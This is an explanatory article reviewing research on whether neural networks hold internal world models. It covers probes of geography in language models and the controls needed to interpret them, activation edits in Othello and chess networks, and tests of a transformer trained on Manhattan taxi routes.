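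Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance, but he says his results don't show that language models lack world models. Each entity vector is already assigned to a specific entity, whereas a language model has to work out the entity from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do the place names. The largest language model he tested has 7 billion weights, so larger ones may differ more from the static vectors.

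### Countries, centuries and what lies within them

A predictor that uses only a place's country would directly test Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about country features. Barenholtz built one that takes each place's true country and outputs the average coordinates of the training places there. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model in the comparison. A similar predictor that used only the century in which someone died scored 1.00 after rounding. A high R² on these datasets is therefore possible without any information about where a place lies within its country.

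To measure that finer knowledge, he subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0. GloVe scored 0.06 for latitude, Pythia 0.20 and Llama-2 0.35. Within centuries, no representation scored above 0.14. By this measure, most of the language models' advantage comes from predicting the right country or century.

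But the measure probably understates what the activations contain. Nearly all the variation in the world's coordinates is between countries, so a probe trained on the whole world gains little from using weaker signals about position within a country. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that the country could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Gurnee and Tegmark's separate probe for places in the United States, which Barenholtz didn't reanalyse, had an R² of 0.80 on the same model. The state a place is in might explain much of that, just as the country does for the world.

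Leaving out whole continents is a harder test. Every representation then did worse than guessing the average coordinates of the missing places. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, its median longitude error was about 150 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between Chicago and Afghanistan.

This rules out the idea that latitude and longitude are each a single straight direction in the activations for the whole globe. A model might still have good regional maps that use different directions in the activations, and a probe trained on Europe and Asia would then fail in America. The waves that Karkada and colleagues describe would cause a similar failure, because a sum of waves that matches longitude over part of the globe need not match it elsewhere.

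Some geographical structure transfers between continents. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied the relation "is part of", as in Tokyo and Japan, or Japan and Eastern Asia. They fitted linear maps from the activations for a place to those for the larger unit that contains it, using Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested the maps on Asia and Africa. In four language models, the method picked the right country or region 70% to 77% of the time. The researchers kept only relations that the models already got right, so these figures don't measure how much geography the models have learned. The results suggest that the models organise places by membership in a similar way across continents, which fits Barenholtz's finding that membership explains most of the decoded coordinates.

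### Controls for a probing result

Two other controls test for problems more basic than word associations. The first is to shuffle the labels, so that Paris might get Lima's coordinates, and retrain the probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of city locations, did this ten times and reported one minus the ratio of the real error to the shuffled error. A probe that is off by 1,000 km on real labels and 4,000 km on shuffled ones would score 0.75. Sakata and colleagues shuffled the labels only when testing, and accuracy fell from at least 74% to below 2%. Shuffling is a weak control, however, and static embeddings pass it easily because they do contain information about the true locations.

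The second is to probe an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Similarly, the paper reports that a simple probe could use a randomly initialised language model's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. Random layers transform the input words but keep them distinguishable, so a probe can still learn which words go with which label.

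A probe can sometimes score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network trained to design molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had clearly taught it something, but these probes couldn't detect it.

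The table sets out the five controls, including what remains possible after a probe passes each one.

| Result that undermines a probe's success | Simpler explanation | What passing the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe does as well on shuffled labels | It memorises items | The input words may contain the answer |
| An untrained network does as well | The input and architecture are enough | Training may have added only word associations |
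| Static embeddings do as well | Fixed word associations are enough | The model may have richer associations of the same kind |
| A predictor that knows only the group does as well | Sorting into countries or centuries is enough | The order within groups may still be poor |
| The probe fails when whole groups are missing | The probe learned the groups' positions from its labels | The model may not use the information |

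A probe can fail the tests in the last two rows even when the activations contain the finer structure, as the within-country correlations show.

Removing the obvious words from the test items does not replace these controls. In a study of emotions in language models, researchers had a model write stories about a character's feeling without naming it. Barenholtz took stories covering 12 emotions, which someone else had generated from the same instructions, and could identify the right emotion from averaged word vectors 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story about someone who has lost his job and his wife can share vocabulary with other stories about desperation without using the word "desperate".

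He recommends tests in which the property differs from what the words suggest, such as a place whose described location doesn't match its name. Tasks in which a model must work out positions from the prompt are similar. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a peak R² of only 0.37 to 0.40 on such tasks, which included reasoning about spatial relations and carrying out spatial programs. These scores are much lower than those for famous places but may be better evidence of computation, because averaged word vectors discard word order. The same comparison would help with probes for the pieces on a game board or for the truth of a statement.

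### Information that the model may not use

A probe that passes all five controls still can't show that the model uses the information. The activations might contain a location that no later layer reads.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a property that was no use in the network's training task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a network trained on all tenses. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. In a further comparison, starting with random embeddings instead reduced the probe's accuracy from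 82% to 61%.

Large language models show similar gaps between the facts that can be decoded from their activations and the facts they use. Sakata and colleagues tested whether models use these facts by changing the activations. For example, they shifted the activations for "Paris" from the direction for France towards the one for Germany, then checked whether the model now rated Germany as more likely to contain Paris. In Qwen3 14B, the right category for a living thing could be decoded 80% of the time, but such shifts had the intended effect only 12% of the time. For locations, the figures were 76% and 55%.

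Some evidence suggests that models use what they encode about places and dates. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the spatial representations of two small language models and found effects on next-word prediction and on a task that requires geography. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of a single unit in Llama-2-7B that tracked release dates, the model predicted a different decade for a song, film or book. They also set another unit, which tracked location, to zero. In a phrase calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, this raised the loss on "Europe" by 1.97, cutting the word's probability to about a seventh of its earlier value. In five of the ten passages where the loss rose most, the word to be predicted was "Europe". The model evidently used that unit, but perhaps only to tell whether a place was European.

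## Changing the internal state: the Othello and chess experiments

A probe can find information that a model never uses, as it did with tense. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can change it while the model runs and check whether the output changes to match. Board games suit this test because the rules determine the legal moves on any board, even one that exists only in the edited activations.

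### How an intervention works

Suppose a linear probe can tell from a network's activations whether a certain square holds a black disc. The probe's weights give a direction d for that state. The researcher picks a position, imagines one change to it, and works out which moves would be legal before and after the change. Then they run the network on the original moves and add a multiple of the direction partway through:

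x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation vector at some layer and α is the size of the edit. The input stays the same. If the network uses what the probe reads, its output should now fit the changed board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this condition "causal".

Any large enough change to a network's internal state will disrupt its output, so a changed output alone proves little. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length and check that it doesn't have the same effect. This control matters most when the prediction is vague, for example that the model will become less certain. In the main Othello and chess experiments, edited networks were compared only with unedited ones. The results are still informative, because random damage is very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on the specific altered board.

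### A network that saw only moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Each token stood for the square where a player had put a disc, and the data contained no board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, the figure was 5.17%.

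Memorised games can't explain the first result. The researchers chose one of Black's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A network trained on the remaining games still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it hadn't seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. A nonlinear probe can work out some of the board state itself, but the same kind of probe got more than 25% wrong on an untrained network, so training had evidently added information about the board.

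Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one chosen square as having a different state, since a nonlinear probe doesn't supply a single direction to add. They did this in the fourth layer and again in every later layer, because later layers also use activations from before the edit.

To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board and took that many of the network's top predictions. They counted as errors both the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it, so one wrong move adds two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Since any imperfect list has at least two errors, at least 94% of the lists produced with an edit were perfect.

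The edits worked even better on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared to 2.59. The network can't have seen these boards in training, so it must have some way of working out legal moves from the state of individual squares.

Editing one square at a time also shows which squares a prediction depends on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as expected if it had learned some strategy from its data.

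### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than "black" and "white"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%, higher than the 98.7% that nonlinear probes achieved with the black and white labels.

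The reason is simple arithmetic. Let m be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then

c = m × t

where +1 means black. A linear probe can only add up weighted features, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. If the network stores m but not c, a linear probe can still tell empty squares from filled ones, but it has to guess the colours. About 53% of squares are empty in the data, so such a probe should score about 53 + 47/2, or 76%, close to the figure for black and white.

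Storing m also makes the network's task easier. A move is legal if it starts a line of "yours" that ends in "mine", whichever colour the player has, so one rule works for both sides. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives the same explanation and reports that a linear probe with these labels works even on a one-layer Othello network.

Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear, but their labels didn't match the variable the network stored. A probe may therefore fail more because of the researcher's choice of labels than because of the model.

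With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a vector at each layer. They could also remove a disc. The table gives the average number of errors per position.

| Change to the board | No edit | Edit with a nonlinear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The edits worked only when they covered enough layers. An edit at one layer can fail even if the network uses its internal representation of the board, perhaps because other layers restore the original state. A failed edit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

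Nanda and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty late in the game, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a network can often find the legal moves without working out every colour. But editing the internal board in this phase still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network probably uses both the shortcut and the board.

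### One algorithm or many local rules

These edits show that the network uses a board state, but not how it computes that state from the moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim analysis from 2024, found many separate rules for small parts of the board. A programmer would probably write one short procedure instead, which would go through the game move by move and turn over the trapped discs each time. One of the network's rules is that if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably "yours". This rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the network then reaches the right answer only in later layers.

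Some units mainly tracked the number of moves played, which helps predict legal moves because corners are almost never legal early on. Others recognised the line patterns that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, and units in three layers recognised about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The analysis suggests that the network uses a collection of independent heuristics, but it couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

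Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicts the unit's activation. In one layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in each unit's activation for 913 of 2,048 units.

They also tested whether the units affected the model's predictions by switching off, for each square, the units linked to one line pattern. As a control, they switched off the same units in positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by 3.1 in the control positions. For squares away from the centre, it fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, ten times as often as in the controls. The units have a fairly specific effect, but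 in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence of circuits that carry changes of ownership through the game and don't work by such rules.

All of these results come from one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, the models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, models that started from random weights made illegal moves 36% to 74% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 2.8% to 6.2% even with all the data.

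Yuan and Søgaard then looked for linear maps to align the activations of different models. The aligned activations were up to 99% similar, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But they compared activations from the final layer, which determine the next move. Models that have learned the same legal moves might look alike there whether or not they track the board. The retest shows that many architectures can learn Othello, but the edits remain better evidence that a network uses a representation of the board.

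Whether local rules count against a world model depends on how "world model" is defined. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition does not limit how the network computes the board. Readers of the 2024 analysis also pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves runs a long series of local checks. Going through the game move by move can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so many local rules working in parallel may be close to the best that such a network can do.

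Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise hold that heuristics and more general mechanisms can coexist in one model. They draw on accounts of representation that require an internal state to help cause the behaviour and to explain its success, and Othello-GPT's internal board state seems to meet both requirements.

The local rules matter more for the board's reliability. An edit replaces the board after the network has computed it, so it tests only the step from board to moves. Success on unreachable boards therefore doesn't show that the network would compute an unusual board correctly from an unusual series of moves. A collection of heuristics could be right in nearly every random game and still fail on rare combinations, which random testing would probably miss.

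### Editing a chessboard

Chess has more kinds of pieces and more complicated rules than Othello. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used simple prompts to test whether networks track the board, based on their outputs alone. When each move is written as a starting square and a destination, a researcher can supply only the starting square and check whether the network outputs a square that the piece there can reach.

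Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million human chess games. Earlier attempts to probe and edit an Othello network trained on human games had gone poorly, and he suspected that the network had been trained on too few games. His larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. Linear probes of its internal state correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network.

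He found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. If the edit worked, the network's moves should then be legal on a board without the piece. He tried this in 5,000 positions, with five moves from each.

| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
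| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

An edit could achieve much of the rise from about 41% to 92% just by discouraging moves from the missing piece's square, because most of the illegal moves without an edit were attempts to move that piece. The column for the real board provides better evidence. In the larger network, 92.0% of the moves after the edit were legal without the piece, and 85.4% were legal with it. At least 6.6% must therefore have been legal only because the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the empty square. Discouraging one piece from moving wouldn't produce such moves. As a side effect, the edit blurred the positions of other pieces.

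Karvonen found that the networks also estimated the players' skill. After 20 random opening moves, the larger network scored 16.7% against Stockfish. Adding a direction for high skill raised this to 43.2%. Random openings look like weak play, so the network had apparently been predicting the moves of weak players. Its ordinary moves were a poor guide to how well it could play, and the same can be true of a fine-tuned model's answers and what it represents.

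### Opponents that force illegal moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for sequences of legal moves that would lead a chess network to make an illegal move. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million weights, on six sets of games and with four objectives. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal continuations, so that it would learn the rules and not which moves are good. The other two each combined one of these objectives with a second loss, which trained the activations so that a linear probe could read the board from them.

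On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had programs play White against each network from 1,000 openings. The most successful program looked one move ahead and chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The table shows how often a variant of this program, which adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies, forced an error.

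| Training games | Next token | All legal moves | Next token + board | All legal moves + board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 10 million random | 99.4% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 91.1% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 64.4% | 98.5% | 66.1% | 99.0% |
| 16 million human | 48.1% | 95.1% | 41.7% | 94.7% |

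Every network was vulnerable to attack. Training on more data made the networks more robust, especially when they were trained with next-token prediction on large sets of well-played games. But the network trained on human games with next-token prediction was reliable mainly in familiar positions. The original version of the attack succeeded against it in about 39% of games that started from openings in its training data. The success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60.

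Training on all legal moves seems to have made the networks much worse on Stockfish and human games, but part of this comes from the length of the games. The training data contained no games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. Against an opponent that moved at random, games with the next-token network trained on human play lasted 50 moves on average, probably because it usually won. The all-legal-moves objective doesn't train a network to pick winning moves, so games with it lasted longer, 132 moves on average, and gave the network more chances to make a mistake. On 10 million random games, the same objective made networks last longer against the original attack, 81 moves instead of 52, which suggests that it helped them learn the rules.

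Besides illegal moves, Balogh and Jelasity counted as errors any predictions that the game was over when it wasn't. Some of these false endings may copy the data, since about 70% of the human games had ended early, usually by resignation. Copying doesn't explain all of them, because false endings also made up about half of the original attack's successes for the next-token network trained on 10 million random games, which contained no resignations.

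### Whether the chess networks use the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the decoded board has no causal role in the next move. One reason is that training for a readable board left the networks about as easy to trick with the attacks, even though it made the probes nearly perfect in those trained on large datasets.

They also built an opponent that chose moves to increase the probe's errors. It succeeded, but it forced the next-token network trained on human games into an illegal move in only about 6% of games, compared with 11% for random moves. Of the illegal moves this opponent forced from networks with large training sets, at most 19% would have been legal on the decoded board. So when these networks played an illegal move, the decoded board was usually accurate enough to show that it was illegal.

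Finally, they calculated the direction in which the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the move prediction, and the direction that would improve the decoded board. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so small changes at that layer could improve one with hardly any effect on the other.

This evidence is less direct than Karvonen's because Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit the activations. They also probed only the last layer, where a network may already have used the board to choose its move. Karvonen's results for different layers support this explanation. When he edited a single layer of his smaller network, the share of moves that were legal on the altered board was 7.7% for the first layer, peaked at 85.5% for the fifth, and fell to 42.5% for the eighth and last, close to the 41.0% he found with no edit. A network could use the board in its middle layers and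 still carry a copy in its last layer that no longer affects the move, so both studies could be right about the layers they tested. But the networks also differed in size, notation and training, so the layers may not be the whole explanation.

The studies also set different standards. Karvonen asked whether changing the network's internal board usually changes its move, while Balogh and Jelasity asked whether any legal sequence leads to an error. A network can use its board and still fail the second test, either because the board is sometimes wrong or because the network misapplies the rules to a correct one. Either fault could explain one of the most common errors, which was trying to move a piece that was blocked or otherwise unable to move. Correcting the board in the middle layers just before a forced error could help tell the two faults apart. If that prevented the illegal move, the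 network had been using an incorrect board.

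## Testing whole sequences: the Manhattan taxi model

The best chess networks almost always chose legal moves in ordinary games, but they all made illegal moves against opponents that searched for their weaknesses. High accuracy on the next move can be even more misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that has learned nothing about a game but still picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

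The game is a variant of Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. The program ignores the board and picks a column at random. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full and every choice is legal in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, of positions.

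Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the rules of such a domain if it identifies exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. But a model that is only nearly right about next moves, like the random program, may have recovered none of them.

### Comparing continuations instead of single moves

Their tests build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages. As in the lift example, two states differ if some continuation is legal from one but illegal from the other.

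That continuation may be long. Suppose column 3 holds 10 discs on one board and 996 on another, and the remaining columns are nearly empty on both. All seven moves are legal on either board. The shortest continuation that separates the boards is five discs dropped into column 3, because the fuller board has room for only four. A test that checks only the next move can't show whether a model treats these boards differently.

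A language model gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues needed a cut-off. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%. They then measure what they call compression and distinction. Compression here means treating equivalent histories alike, not encoding data in fewer bits.

To measure compression, the researchers pick a state and two different histories that lead to it. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also allows them after the other. If it rejects any token, the pair fails. The score is the pass rate averaged over many states, and a perfect model scores 1.

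The distinction test uses histories that lead to two different states, A and B. Some continuations are legal from A but not from B, and recall is the share of the shortest of these that the model allows after A and rejects after B. Precision is the share of the shortest continuations the model allows after A but not after B that are actually legal only from A.

The random Connect 4 program allows every move after every history, so it would get a perfect compression score but a recall of zero. Both measures are therefore necessary. They require a domain with a finite number of states and known, fixed rules, such as a board game or a street map, which excludes most of what people write about.

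### Routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW, followed by an end marker. It doesn't name the intersections along the way, so a network has to infer the taxi's position from these directions.

The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route. The first set contained the shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For the second, they randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic and used the new shortest paths. The third set contained random walks, in which the taxi takes random turns and the "destination" is wherever it ends up.

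All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their top-ranked turn was almost always legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. They did worse on the other tests. In the detour test, a program sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the network had to continue from there.

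| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The low distinction scores of the shortest-path networks partly result from the cut-off. A network that has learned to take the shortest route gives a very low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts this as rejecting the turn. Low recall may therefore reflect a preference for short routes as well as missing streets.

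The detour results are harder to explain away, because any legal route to the destination counts as a success. Shortest paths in the test data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes would contain no detour. The shortest-path network completed 69% of its routes, so it must have failed after nearly every detour.

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half of the states. With continuations of a single turn, its compression score was 1.0, so the problem appeared only further along the route. The failure rate of one half depends heavily on the cut-off. At 10%, compression fell to 0.16. At 0.01%, the network did much better, with compression at 0.79 and recall still at 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but recall collapsed to 0.11. No cut-off let the network pass every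 test.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They had each network write routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and followed each route on the real map. Whenever a turn was illegal, their program added a new street that made as many of the following turns legal as possible. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers above others. As a control, they took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, so that as many routes contained an error as in the network's output. The altered routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

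The researchers concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) publicized the conclusion that a model could give near-perfect driving directions without having formed an accurate internal map. But the control rules out only random errors in writing out a route. A model with a correct map could also produce impossible streets if it sometimes placed the taxi at the wrong intersection and gave directions from there.

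### The same contrast in Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and the other on championship games. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. Its compression score means that it almost never treated two openings alike when they led to the same board.

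Experts avoid many legal moves, so the cut-off may again partly explain the low scores. But detours had a similar effect to those in Manhattan. When a program replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, only 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal. At least 96% of the other network's games stayed legal, even with half of the moves replaced.

The network trained on random games is also the one in which editing the internal board reliably changed the predicted moves. Tests on outputs and tests on activations agree for that network, but not for the taxi network trained on random walks.

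### A map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave each intersection its own direction. They then read the taxi's position at any moment by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. On new rides, the method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections.

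This alone would have shown little, because Vafa and colleagues had already trained a probe that identified the current intersection 99% of the time, and a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. So Beckmann and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the position, using the same general method as the Othello and chess experiments.

The researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi reached one of them, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the network's activations and added the other's. If the network uses the position, it should now choose the move that would be right from the other intersection. It did so in 93% of a sample of 200 such cases. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections.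 Across all the cases the researchers could construct, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections.

The researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets between intersections. They trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict which intersection the taxi would reach by moving that way. At intersections left out of the training data, the probes picked the right neighbour out of more than 4,500 candidates 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers. In another test, the researchers put the direction representing an intersection into the network's activations, fed the network a move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. For 76.6% of the streets, it was the correct neighbour's. The evidence for streets is good, but less complete than the evidence for intersections.

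The network also keeps a running record of the taxi's position. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from the activations at earlier steps of a ride, accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the information about the taxi's moves lowered it only to 99.0%. So the network mostly finds the current position by updating recent ones instead of adding up all the moves since the start.

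A pair of directions in the network's activations encodes the bearing of the destination. The researchers call this pair a goal compass. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%.

### How a network with a correct map makes illegal turns

The network's activations at each layer have 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to one another. There are more intersections than that, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which they call superposition. The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

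Superposition can make features interfere with one another. In one of their toy networks, five features had to share two dimensions, and when each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so when one feature is active with a strength of 1, a readout for its neighbour shows 0.31 even if the neighbour is absent. Superposition works best when few features are active at once, because interference is then rare. A taxi is at only one intersection at a time, so the map is a good candidate for superposition.

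In the taxi network, the intersections' directions overlap more than lack of space alone would require. Most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions, and each direction is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour (a cosine of 0.67). At that angle, if the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500, the readout for the neighbour is about 334, so the true intersection leads by 166. If the signal weakens to 200, the lead shrinks to 66, and noise that was harmless before can make the wrong intersection the most active.

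Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal weakens on unusual routes. When they had the network write routes between random intersections, as Vafa and colleagues had done to draw the map, the typical distance to the destination was 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. Conditions were worst when a ride had already lasted at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such steps made up 0.1% of the steps in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the test, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal endings.

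Detours create the same conditions. In the harder version of the test, a program forces the network's least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, and that turn nearly always leads away from the destination. Long, improbable rides weakened the position signal, but a single forced turn didn't weaken it more than an ordinary one.

The network can mistake its position and still make a legal turn, because it places intersections with the same legal moves close together. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a situation allows. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the intersections' directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next turn will still be legal, and it can then recover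 the right position from its record of earlier positions. When a mistake did lead to an illegal turn, the two intersections typically shared only about a third of their legal moves.

Interference between neighbours explains only some of the failures. In 29% of the illegal turns, the signal was so weak that the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one. In another 16%, a separate signal for giving up became active late in the ride, along with a lot of noise.

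### What correcting the position fixed

If the map is sound and the position signal is the problem, strengthening that signal should help. After each move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the taxi's true intersection to the model's activations.

| Test | Normal | With position strengthened | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes between random intersections without illegal turns | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
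| Successful rides with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 | 35% |

This kind of experiment, which the chess studies lacked, separates errors in the internal state from errors in using it. For routes between random intersections, the result supports the researchers' explanation well. For detours, about three quarters of the failures remained. Some of these didn't involve illegal turns, since about 11% of the rides in a larger run ended with the network stopping somewhere other than the destination. The edit may also have been too weak, or at the wrong layer, to restore the position fully. The network had a usable map but couldn't reliably locate itself on it, and the researchers supplied the correct position from outside.

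They also question the compression score, which is meant to test whether a network recognises that two histories have led to the same place. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, the activations at the end of both histories indicated the correct intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test. When they kept the histories the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest. Distant destinations lead to longer continuations, in which the position signal has more chances to fail.

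The scoring rule makes this problem worse. A pair passes only if all 30 continuations pass in full, which is about 2,550 moves at a typical length of 85. If disagreements occurred independently, one in every 3,700 moves would be enough to fail half of the pairs, so a low score can come from rare errors late in a route. A model can also score high by making the same mistakes after both routes in a pair. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves, compression reached 0.40 very early in training, when fewer than 2% of its routes stayed on real streets.

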